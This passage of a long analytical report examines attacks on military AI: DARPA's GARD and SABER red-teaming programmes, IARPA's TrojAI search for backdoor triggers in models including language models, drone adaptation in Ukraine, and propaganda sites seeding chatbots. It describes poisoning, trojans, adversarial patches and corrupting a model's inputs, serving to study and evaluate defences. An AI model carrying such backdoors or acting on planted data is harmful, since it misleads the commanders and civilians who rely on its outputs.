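| Model | Alters it directly |
| Feed to the deployed model | Degrades it |
| Deployed model | Probes it to extract the model or its training data |
| The scene, while the system is in use | Adds a patch or a backdoor trigger |

The outdoor experiments with patches on cars covered only the last row. The first row describes what could happen if Ukrainian developers retrain a detector on trucks that Russian crews have painted.

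The red team also has to be a realistic opponent, with roughly the knowledge, time and money that an enemy would have, and the freedom to choose a crude method when that works best. The test has to run for several rounds. In the Go experiments, whichever side had adapted last looked like the winner, so a single round would have been misleading.

Each round is also expensive because detecting an attack's effect takes many runs. Suppose a drone normally completes 80 percent of its missions and an attack lowers this to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, testers need about 80 flights with the attack and 80 without it. Comparing four versions of the attack with the same 80 unattacked flights takes about 400 flights in total. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more.

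The Pentagon has known for some time that it lacked such tests. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues wrote in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020) that researchers had not sufficiently investigated how to evaluate the security of machine-learning models. The paper came from a working group with members from the Army, the National Security Agency and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office. The group also criticised researchers for concentrating on the model and neglecting the steps before and after it.

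Five years later, Bastian listed six phases of testing that the Pentagon uses for ordinary cybersecurity and wrote that no equivalent existed for AI. He had also co-written the 2020 paper, so this is more an informed person repeating his complaint than independent confirmation. He was also trying to attract bidders to a new programme, and public slides wouldn't describe any classified testing.

### GARD: shared tools for testing defences

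By 2020, DARPA was funding research on how to defend machine-learning systems through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often evaluated them with simplistic measures. The agency wanted a theory of why these systems are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios.

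The researchers came from Google, IBM, the University of Chicago and two defence-research organisations, MITRE and Two Six Technologies. They released four products to the public:

- **Armory** is a virtual testbed for running repeatable evaluations of defences.
- **The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox** is software for attacking and defending models.
- **APRICOT** is a dataset for studying how well physical patches work against object detectors.
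- **A self-study collection** from Google contains "test dummies", each representing a common approach to building a defence.

Inventors had tested their own defences badly, which embarrassed the field, and these tools address that problem. A common testbed makes it easier for an outsider to check a claim. But Armory is virtual, so a defence that does well there has not yet been tested against dust, glare or an opponent who attacks the data link instead.

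In March 2024, DARPA official Matt Turek said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed up its adoption of AI. He called the programme's defences state of the art and said the military could adapt the tools to its own needs. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

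The article gives no test results for those defences and names no fielded system that uses them. The transfer gave the AI office the means to test and harden its models, but any change to a drone or targeting system depended on what the office and the suppliers did next.

### TrojAI: searching for hidden triggers

The intelligence agencies have their own research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). Its TrojAI programme dealt with backdoors, which IARPA calls trojans. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An adversary who poisoned the model could make it classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

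TrojAI began in 2020, and its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The programme assumed that a buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and can't see how it was trained, so the buyer has to find any trojan by examining the model itself.

Test teams built 19,264 models to develop and test trojan detectors, and about half of the models contained trojans. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams practised on some of the models and then submitted detection software, which NIST ran on models the researchers had never seen. IARPA posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

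The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works much less well on larger models. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that reliably pushes the model towards one answer. It takes far more computing and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the more successful method and report acceptable results for it in more than half of the rounds.

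The main score, known as AUC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Round | Hidden test models | Best trigger-inversion score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
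| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These scores overstate how useful the detectors would be in practice, because half of the test models were poisoned. Under standard statistical assumptions, a detector with a score of 0.92 could catch 84 percent of poisoned models while wrongly flagging 16 percent of clean ones. When half of the models are poisoned, 84 percent of its alarms are correct. That share falls to about 5 percent when only 1 model in 100 is poisoned, so a procurement office that rejected every flagged model would mostly be rejecting clean ones.

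The perfect score for language models comes from a test on only 12 models. The poisoned ones all had fixed phrases as triggers, and every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. Testers later ran the four best detectors on another set of models with less reliable triggers, which could still serve an enemy who gets many chances to use them. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Less reliable triggers made much less difference in an earlier round on question answering, where the median score fell by less than 0.05.

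In a large language model, a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, which is much harder to search for than a fixed phrase. This helps explain why Reese and colleagues report perfect detection but also call large language models a "security crisis".

The programme also found that clean models can have weaknesses that look like trojans. If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Detectors often flagged such models, and the contest counted these as false alarms. The warnings might still be useful to an army, since an enemy can exploit an accidental weakness just as well as a planted one.

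Removing a trojan is still an unsolved problem. The methods the teams tried can make a trigger work less often, but the model's owner can't be sure that nothing is left. An army that finds a trojan in a model during a war therefore can't be sure of fixing it without replacing the model, which could make its adaptation cycle considerably longer.

Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in real-world use. Researchers ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is mildly reassuring, but the detectors would probably miss a carefully made trigger, and public repositories may be the wrong place to look for one aimed at a military.

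TrojAI's datasets are public, and other researchers use them. But the report's chapter on commercial and governmental impact mainly discusses risks and precautions, and names no fielded system that anyone changed because of TrojAI. It recommends that organisations set up a red team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems.

### SABER: attacking vehicles and drones in the field

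DARPA is trying to build such a red team through its current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). According to DARPA's *SABER*, the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated the attacks described in the academic literature in operational settings. RAND had advised the Pentagon to repeat its sensor experiments on the models the Pentagon actually uses. SABER comes closer to that than GARD or TrojAI did, because it targets ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years.

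The red team will combine physical changes to the scene, adversarial attacks on models, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare. It may use any of these to get in, but the attack has to affect the AI, for example by breaking into a camera to corrupt the images that a model receives. Jamming a drone's radio link is not enough on its own. Combining the methods matters because one can make another more effective. In Bastian's outline of the drone exercise, electronic attack removes the human operator's control, so the drone has to rely on its own perception, and the red team then manipulates what it perceives.

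| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar and a vegetation index | Cameras, possibly thermal |
| Movement | Predictable paths | Can approach from any direction |
| Owner's aim | Raise average speed | Complete reconnaissance or strike missions |
| Red team's aim | Lower average speed | Make the missions fail |

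The plan lasts 24 months. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, an interview with Bastian, describes four months of preparation, nine months on ground vehicles, nine on drones, and a final stage for writing up the lessons. Each nine-month exercise has four experiments, at the end of the first, third, sixth and ninth months. An experiment lasts at least a week. The 400 flights in the earlier example would require about 57 flights a day if the experiment lasted one week.

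DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team will try white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, which presumably means that the attackers can't even query the model. Nobody has good evidence on how much secrecy protects a military model, because the experiments with tiny pictures and those with roof decals gave conflicting results. Running the same attacks on a real vehicle with different levels of access would be a much better test.

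#### How DARPA will score the red team

The slides define the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 / (θ_P · *P* + θ_T · *T* + θ_C · *C*)

Here *P* is the share of its normal performance that the system keeps under attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. DARPA wants *R* to rise by 40 percent between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

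This score does not show whether an attack has become more effective or just quicker and cheaper to produce, a difference that would matter to the owner of the system under attack. As an invented example, suppose the weights are equal, *T* and *C* are both 0.5, and an attack slows a vehicle from 10 kilometres per hour to 6, so *P* is 0.6. Then *R* is about 1.9, and the goal is about 2.6. The team could reach the goal by slowing the vehicle to 1.4 kilometres per hour, or by leaving the attack unchanged and cutting the time and cost of producing it from 0.5 to about 0.27 each.

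The first event, a month into the exercise, is also a poor baseline because DARPA expects the red team to have little or no capability by then. Some of the team's later improvement will therefore come from getting to know the vehicle. SABER's stated hypothesis is that a red team with the latest tools does better than one without them. Testing that properly would require a second team without the tools, and the public plan doesn't include one.

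Recording *T* could still be very useful. The exposure calculation earlier in this report used a guess of 60 days for the time an attacker needs to develop a new method, and SABER could replace that guess with a measurement. It won't provide a similar measurement for the defender. DARPA told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense" and that making the target systems more robust is out of scope. The red team will share feedback with the systems' owners, but the two sides won't take turns responding to each other during the tests.

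SABER will therefore have repeated rounds in which only one side is required to improve. Its experiments are also two or three months apart, whereas RAND estimated that developing a fix takes days to weeks. A defender working at that speed could replace the model more than once between experiments. SABER will probably show how good an attack can get against a particular vehicle, but provide much less evidence about how long the attack would keep working against an army trying to stop it.

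#### Contracts and timing

DARPA planned to start SABER in November 2025, but the first two known contracts are dated 1 February 2026. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a copy of the official award notice, records $4,699,075 for Lockheed Martin. SAM Daily's notice of the same title (2026) records $3,888,370 for BAE Systems. According to that notice, DARPA agreed to reimburse BAE's costs instead of fixing a price because "limited or no historical data exist" for estimating the effort.

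On 4 May 2026, the software company Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million contract (Kitware, 2026). It is leading the work on physical attacks and will take part in field tests. The announcement contains no findings.

If the 24 months began on 1 February 2026 and the plan has not changed, the first experiment on a ground vehicle was due at the end of June and the second at the end of August. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027, and the programme would end in January 2028. Kitware started later, so these dates may have slipped.

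SABER's red team could prompt changes to a system before the military fields it, when changes are cheapest, but only if the system's owner acts on the team's feedback. DARPA hopes to pass the methods on to other organisations, including the Pentagon's operational testing office and US Cyber Command, which could keep testing after the programme ends.

#### Language models and crowdsourcing

SABER leaves out large language models. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming those but neglecting the older machine learning that guides vehicles and recognises targets. That division is reasonable, but a company testing a general chatbot may not test what happens when an enemy plants a document in a commander's intelligence files. Decision-support systems such as Maven now include language models, so someone in government has to test them for that use.

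Crowdsourced red-teaming, in which many outsiders look for failures, suits language models because anyone with a keyboard can try an attack. It is harder to use in field tests on vehicles. When a prospective bidder asked whether SABER could use a distributed, crowdsourced team, DARPA replied that working on site would make this difficult, but that it wanted a toolkit others could use on a larger scale.

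### Publishing or withholding the findings

GARD and TrojAI released their tools and datasets, but SABER is classified Secret. Everyone at its exercises needs a security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance.

The case for secrecy is that publishing a flaw in a fielded system shows enemies how to attack it. With ordinary software, researchers often tell the supplier first and publish once it has fixed the flaw. Reese and colleagues cite security researchers who gave the software company SAP time to repair its AI platform. Waiting for a repair works less well for learned systems, because the repair may stop one attack but not similar ones, as happened with the ring attack on KataGo. If a truck detector has the same problem, publishing an attack after the repair could still help an enemy find another that works.

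One argument for sharing is that allied armies and civilian companies often build on the same public models, so they may have the same flaws and can't repair the ones they don't know about. Turek made a similar argument for GARD's open tools, which he said would "raise defenses broadly". Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can look for flaws, because foreign researchers can't take part in the classified work and a university that wants to publish may prefer another project.

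Outsiders also need to check the results. A classified red team could try weak attacks and wrongly conclude that a vehicle is safe, and very few people would be in a position to notice. The inventors of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented made the same mistake. Sharing the results would not guarantee action, as Germany's slow response to its own experts' warnings about chaff showed.

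How much secrecy protects a system depends on the kind of attack. Marines found out in a day that they could hide from a detector under a box. An enemy would presumably find this out too, so classifying it would mainly keep it from others on the Marines' own side. But an enemy might never find a pattern calculated from a particular model's parameters without having those parameters, so the model's owner has good reason to keep the pattern secret while the model is in use.

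TrojAI divided its material in this way. The organisers published the methods, the scores and thousands of practice models, but hid the test models so that nobody could tune a detector to them. SABER could similarly withhold the attacks and the names of the vehicles, but publish how often attacks succeeded at each level of access and how long they took to prepare. An enemy would learn little from those figures about how to stop a specific vehicle. They would also be the first public measurements of how quickly an attacker can prepare an attack on a real military system.

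## Adaptation observed in recent wars

The war in Ukraine has produced the longest public record of two armies adapting to each other's drones. The 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran has added evidence about software that helps commanders choose targets. Both wars involved real opponents, which a red team can only imitate. But nobody controlled the conditions, and most of the people who report results have a stake in them.

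### The drone contest in Ukraine

Machine learning systems appeared late in this contest, and most of the adaptations were changes to radios, cables and satellite receivers. The dates below are approximate because both armies kept using old methods alongside new ones.

| Period | New measure | What it answers | Learned system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Small drones flown by radio | – | No |
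| 2022–23 | Jamming of radio and satellite signals | Radio control, satellite guidance | No |
| 2023–24 | Changes of radio frequency, then jammers for the new frequencies | Each other | No |
| From 2024 | Control through a fibre-optic cable | Jamming | No |
| From about 2024 | Machine-vision guidance in the final approach | Jamming | Usually |
| 2026 | Zebra stripes on trucks | Machine vision, if the experts are right | Yes, as the target |
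| 2026 | Navigation by stored map images | Satellite jamming | Possibly |

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequency a drone uses, which blocks the pilot's commands. RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month to all causes. Pilots responded to jamming by switching to frequencies that the enemy's jammers did not cover. The enemy then built jammers for those frequencies, and the pilots switched again.

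In February 2025, RUSI estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset, failed to reach their targets. At those rates, Ukraine had to launch 2.5 to 5 drones for each one that arrived.

Few figures have been published on how long militaries take to adapt in wartime. One comes from Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, who told Congress in 2024 that the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adjusted its jamming, the rate was 6 percent, which meant Ukraine needed about 17 shells per hit instead of about 1.4. The episode shows how fast an army at war can adapt, but not how fast it can retrain or fool a model, because neither the shell nor the jamming required machine learning.

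Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam. Russia used them widely from August 2024, during the fighting in its Kursk region. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The idea was public two years before that article appeared, so buying equipment and training pilots probably took much longer than working out what to do.

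Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs also became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and that researchers attribute the improvement to satellite-related upgrades. Both armies thus found several ways around jamming that required no machine learning.

### What machine vision adds

The most detailed description of machine-vision guidance comes from VPK.name's *Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ* ("Ukraine leads the race with AI"), a Russian summary of a report by the British outlet Forces News. The pilot flies the drone towards a target and presses a button to lock on. The onboard computer then stores the target's outline, colour and texture. If jamming cuts the link, the computer compares each camera frame with the stored features and steers to keep the target in the centre of the picture. Near the end of the flight, it also allows for the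 closing speed and the target's movements.

Engineers have built trackers of this kind from hand-written rules for decades, so a target lock doesn't prove that a drone uses machine learning. Finding a target without the pilot's help is a separate task from tracking it. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes drones that compare camera images with examples uploaded beforehand. The Russian summary adds that developers have trained neural networks to recognise vehicles under nets or partly hidden in bushes, but it gives no success rate.

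Zebra stripes painted on a truck should work best against drones that search for targets on their own, because the stripes may stop a detector from flagging the truck. Once a pilot has seen the truck and locked on, the tracker follows its appearance, including the stripes, and such a bold pattern could even make the truck easier to follow. To break the lock, the crew has to change what the camera sees, for example with smoke or by driving under trees.

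Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that the guidance raises a drone's chance of success from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Those figures do not come from a controlled trial, and her starting point is lower than RUSI's estimate, which implies that 20–40 percent of drones arrived. Depending on which figures are used, the improvement ranges from less than twofold to eightfold. Some of it may also arise because units with the new guidance have better pilots or save it for easier targets.

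An expert interviewed by UNN doesn't expect operators to disappear in the short or medium term. He thinks the operator should guide the drone to the right area before it starts searching, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself could make an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

Ukraine is also trying to adapt faster. In March 2026, Britain announced £500,000 to launch a defence AI centre called A1 at Ukraine's defence ministry. According to VPK.name, the centre is meant to reduce the time between collecting front-line data and installing new software on drones, partly by processing millions of video frames on Western cloud services. The data include recordings of Russian jamming.

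Between 2022 and December 2024, Ukraine collected about 228 years of front-line video, and VPK.name suggests that the total has since doubled. A person watching eight hours a day would need 684 years to watch the first 228, so finding and labelling the few minutes that show a new Russian tactic could be harder than collecting them. VPK.name gives no figure for how long the whole process takes.

Russia has also begun using cameras to avoid jamming. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence technology adviser, that Geran long-range drones can compare the ground below with stored images, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals. Cruise missiles did something similar in the 1980s, before modern machine learning, so the drones may not use machine learning for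 this. Ukraine cannot disguise a landscape by repainting it, as a crew can with a truck, but snow, cloud, darkness and outdated images could still cause errors, depending on the camera and the route.

### Tyres, painted aircraft and decoys

Several disguises in Ukraine have a reputation for fooling AI. The evidence for that is thin.

| Disguise | What observers saw | Who connects it with machine vision | Effect on a model shown? |
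|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on Russian bombers | Tyres laid across the wings and bodies of parked aircraft from 2023 | The chief technology officer of US Central Command | No |
| Painted silhouettes | Flat outlines of aircraft on airfields and of ships on quays | British defence intelligence thought the ships were probably meant to confuse drone operators | No |
| Wooden rocket launchers | Ukrainian copies of American launchers, which drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles in 2022 | Nobody; the drone crews who reported them were people | No, only on people |
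| Zebra stripes on trucks | Painted Russian trucks in occupied Ukraine in 2026 | Two specialists interviewed by RFE/RL | No |

Observers suggested at least three possible purposes for the tyres. They could hide an aircraft's outline from a missile or drone that matches camera images against stored ones, make the aircraft harder to see with a thermal camera, or absorb fragments from a small explosion. Russia could have wanted more than one of these effects. The American official's explanation that tyres make recognition hard is technically reasonable, but it does not establish that they caused any Ukrainian weapon to fail.

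Anyone with a detector and enough photographs could test the idea by comparing aircraft with tyres, aircraft without them, and aircraft with random patterns covering the same area. Du and colleagues found that random patterns on a car's roof considerably lowered a detector's confidence, so tyres might work just by covering part of the aircraft. Even a clear result would apply only to the detector tested.

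Painted silhouettes are flat, so they cast no shadow and don't return a radar echo like an aircraft's. A person looking at a good image will usually notice this. A detector that relies on outlines seen from above might miss it, as might a tired analyst or a satellite operator with a blurry picture. Paint is so cheap that Russia could consider the silhouettes worthwhile without knowing which of these they would fool.

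Ukraine's wooden launchers are the only disguise in the table with a reported effect. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that they had drawn at least ten Russian missiles, but the figure came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in making the decoys look successful. If the figure is right, Russia fired expensive missiles at decoys because people misread drone images. Decoys that fool people could also fool software, but these strikes are not evidence that they do.

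### The airfield strikes of June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian airfields with small drones smuggled into Russia in trucks. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of those.

The SBU said that the drones combined operators with AI. It said that when some drones lost their signal, they continued along a planned route by themselves, and their warheads went off when they reached the target. Press reports said that the Ukrainians had trained the software on pictures of Soviet bombers at a museum in Poltava to recognise the aircraft and their weak points.

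Training the detector on museum aircraft could have been a response to the tyres. The timing fits, as Zelensky said preparations took a little over eighteen months, so they began after the tyres had appeared. But pictures of ordinary museum aircraft would not teach a detector to recognise a bomber covered in tyres. The developers would have had to put tyres on the museum aircraft, edit tyres into the images or add satellite pictures of the real tyre-covered bombers, and no public account describes them doing so. They may just have needed close-up pictures of bombers, which are hard to get when the bombers belong to an enemy.

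The published footage shows drones reaching some bombers that had tyres on their wings. Pilots were steering the drones by video, so the footage doesn't prove that a model recognised the aircraft despite the tyres. Dividing the number of aircraft hit by the number of drones used gives 35 percent on Ukraine's count and 17 percent on the American one. That ratio doesn't show whether a model recognised them either, because several drones may have attacked one aircraft and some may never have taken off.

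### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

The best-known failure of AI in the Iran war was a false warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN on 18 September that the warning had spread across the US military that spring.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* traces the warning about the ship to information from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked at the intelligence more closely,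 found out how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation before anyone acted at sea.

The account depends on anonymous sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. A single source said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not respond to CNN.

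CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Accounts also differ on how the chatbot got its data. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed it a mixture of classified intercepts and open information, while Israel National News describes the chatbot as combining the two. If the analyst pasted in the material, the fix is mostly training and rules for staff. If the chatbot could search classified files itself, someone also has to decide what it may search and how it should mark the source of each claim.

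These accounts describe an error and mention no enemy who planted false data, so the episode is evidence about reliability rather than counter-AI. It also shows that a false statement can spread far once it enters such a system. The second use of AI probably made the problem worse, because it gave a guess the same format as a sourced report. An enemy could try to exploit this by forging a manifest, which is far easier than breaking into a classified network.

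People caught the mistake in time, but one case doesn't show how often they do, and journalists are least likely to hear about the errors that nobody catches. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. The Maritime Executive says that the services have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets.

Checking targets gets harder as the pace rises. Katrina Manson, who wrote the book *Project Maven*, told GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. If 100 people each spent 12 hours a day checking targets, they would have 72 minutes for each target at 1,000 a day and just over 14 minutes at 5,000. Manson also describes an artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why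 the software had flagged each target.

The deadliest known targeting failure of the war may have had nothing to do with AI. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in southern Iran and killed more than 165 people. A preliminary military investigation found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause, and AI's role was unconfirmed, according to the NPR transcript in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. US Central Command had reviewed its targets before the operation, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether the command also did an optional check of the intelligence's accuracy. If outdated records can lead to such a strike, an enemy who wanted to cause one would not need to tamper with a model.

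### Data and computing in the Iran war

Both sides in the war made some use of AI. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, the United States used Maven for targeting, and Iran reportedly used commercial models to find American bases. The commentary predicts that enemies will attack the networks, data centres, undersea cables and data that such systems depend on. It cites the Chinese ship as an example of the danger of mixing data sources, although nobody had tampered with the data in that case.

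Amazon reported in March 2026 that drone strikes had damaged data centres it runs in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Such centres mostly serve ordinary businesses, and an armed force can run its software elsewhere, so the damage alone does not show that any military AI stopped working.

The United States made the clearest attempt to deny data to an opponent's AI. MizarVision, a private Chinese company, uses AI to analyse satellite images, flight data and ship-tracking signals. It claims on its website to have "quickly identified" weapons deployed in the Middle East before the war and to have exposed the refuelling patterns of American carrier groups. It does not disclose its clients or the sources of its data, and it did not answer questions from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

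Wang's *How a Chinese company said it used AI* describes how the company studied the movements of American tanker aircraft, which refuel bombers in flight, to try to work out what the bombers were doing. This illustrates how a model can extract military information from something the owner wasn't trying to hide. An air force could mislead such a model with little effort by sending tankers where no bombers are going. The company's reports are also a sales pitch, and a correct guess is less impressive if it was published after the raid.

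In April, the US government asked American satellite companies to withhold pictures of the Middle East. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that one of them, Planet Labs, then restricted access retroactively from 9 March. Withholding the pictures counts as counter-AI in the broad sense because it was meant to degrade analysis that relies on AI, although human analysts lose access to them too. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, likewise links the request to Chinese firms' disclosures of US military movements.

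Anyone who had already downloaded the pictures presumably kept them. The restriction also did not affect China's own satellites, which form the largest commercial imaging programme outside the United States. Nobody has shown that the restriction made MizarVision's analysis worse, or that Iran hit anything because of that analysis.

### The Pravda network and chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, which led researchers to suspect that they were meant for chatbots. According to ExecutiveGov, research from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat propaganda, and follow-up work by the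 Atlantic Council found that popular chatbots cited the network's sites.

Studies disagree sharply about how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false stories. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 of these stories and reported in March 2025 that 33 percent of the answers repeated them. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put the share at 5 percent across four chatbots in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. They also reported that 8 percent of answers referred to Pravda sites.

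Part of the gap comes from the wording of the questions. NewsGuard asked the chatbots about each story neutrally, in a leading form that assumed it was true, and as a malicious user would. That is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate what a typical user sees. Alyukov and colleagues argued that chatbots cite the network mainly when reliable sources have written little on a subject, so a search turns up few other pages.

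This explanation is less reassuring for intelligence staff than for ordinary users, because intelligence staff often ask about obscure ships, villages and units, for which reliable sources are scarce. The rate for military questions could therefore be much higher than the low average, though neither study tested such questions.

The studies also don't establish how the Pravda network's stories get into chatbots' answers. If a chatbot searches the web and quotes a Pravda page, the network has altered a deployed model's input, and the owner can fix the problem by blocking the site. If the articles have entered the training data, the network has poisoned the model, which is much harder to repair. The laboratory result that 250 documents can plant a backdoor doesn't settle the question, because those documents trained a model to react to an unusual trigger that appeared nowhere else, whereas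 a false story about Ukraine competes with many true ones.

The Pentagon offers commercial language models to its staff, so material from a propaganda site could reach military users through them. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, a commentary on synthetic deception, Nicholas Krohley (2025) writes that the military's AI platforms are "only as good as their inputs". None of the Pravda research shows that the network changed a military decision.

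### Proving that a model was fooled

Both sides have reasons to keep quiet about a successful attack on a model. The attacker wants the method to keep working, and the victim doesn't want to confirm that it works. They keep failed attacks secret for similar reasons. Drone makers, security services and analysis companies, by contrast, gain from publicising AI's successes. The public record therefore probably contains too many stories of AI working and too few of it failing under attack.

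Even genuine video can mislead. Footage of a drone hitting Russian vehicles spread online in April 2026, and Dagens' *A fix to manpower needs?* reports that observers inferred onboard guidance because the drone made no visible manual corrections near the end. A good pilot with a clear signal could fly the same way. The article also links this type of drone, the Hornet, to a Ukrainian volunteer project, whereas the Hornets attacking trucks on Russia's supply roads are American-made. Viewers who can't tell who built a drone are unlikely to know what software it carries.

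Published footage also omits most misses. Suppose that 200 of a hypothetical army's 1,000 trucks have stripes, and that drones destroy 10 percent of the plain trucks and 5 percent of the striped ones. Stripes then halve the risk, but the videos show 80 plain trucks and 10 striped trucks burning. Someone who saw the 10 might conclude that stripes are useless, and someone who compared the two totals might think they cut the risk by a factor of eight. To work out the real effect, viewers would need to know how many trucks of each kind were on the road.

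A single miss is weak evidence that striped paint protects a truck from drones. If drones miss 30 percent of plain trucks because of jamming, wind and pilot error, and 40 percent of striped ones, the paint causes only a quarter of the misses on striped trucks, so any particular miss probably has another cause. An analyst would need records of about 360 attacks on each kind of truck, made under similar conditions, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Ukraine's drone units may have such records, but publishing them would help Russia choose its next paint scheme.

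A confirmed battlefield attack on a learned model must meet three conditions: the model was in military use, an enemy acted deliberately against it, and the action caused a wrong output. None of the cases described here meets all three. Nobody has shown that the tyres or stripes caused a wrong output. The Chinese ship case involved a wrong output but no sign of enemy action. The Pravda network comes closest, since chatbots have repeated its stories, but the researchers tested civilian products.

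The count of zero covers only a handful of well-known cases, so it is not an estimate of how many attacks have happened, or even of how many have been confirmed somewhere. To confirm an attack, investigators would need the image the drone recorded, the software it was running and the label the software gave. They could then remove the disguise from the image, run the software again and see whether the label changed. The drone's owner could do this routinely with recorded video, and an enemy could do it with a computer recovered from a crash.

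## Rival militaries' writings and expert exercises on attacking AI

Militaries say little about attacks on each other's models, but Chinese and American officers publish a good deal about how they would like to carry them out. Western governments have also paid researchers to study what such attacks might lead to. These texts are decent evidence of what each side wants and worries about, but much weaker evidence of what either can do.

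### Chinese plans for "counter-AI warfare"

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is teaching its troops "counter-AI warfare", according to Defense One (2025). The methods include feeding poisoned data into an opponent's systems, overloading battlefield computers with noise, and changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Troops also practise noticing when their own machines are wrong.

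The army's newspaper, PLA Daily, described the concept in May 2025 in a series on "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for warfare that uses AI and related technologies. It argued that the most reliable way to "break intelligence" is to attack data, algorithms and computing power at once.

This makes some sense, because a learned system is of little use if any of the three fails. If each attack independently has a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. But an army that tries all three at once also reveals all three to the enemy, and the British hesitated to use chaff because of that kind of exposure.

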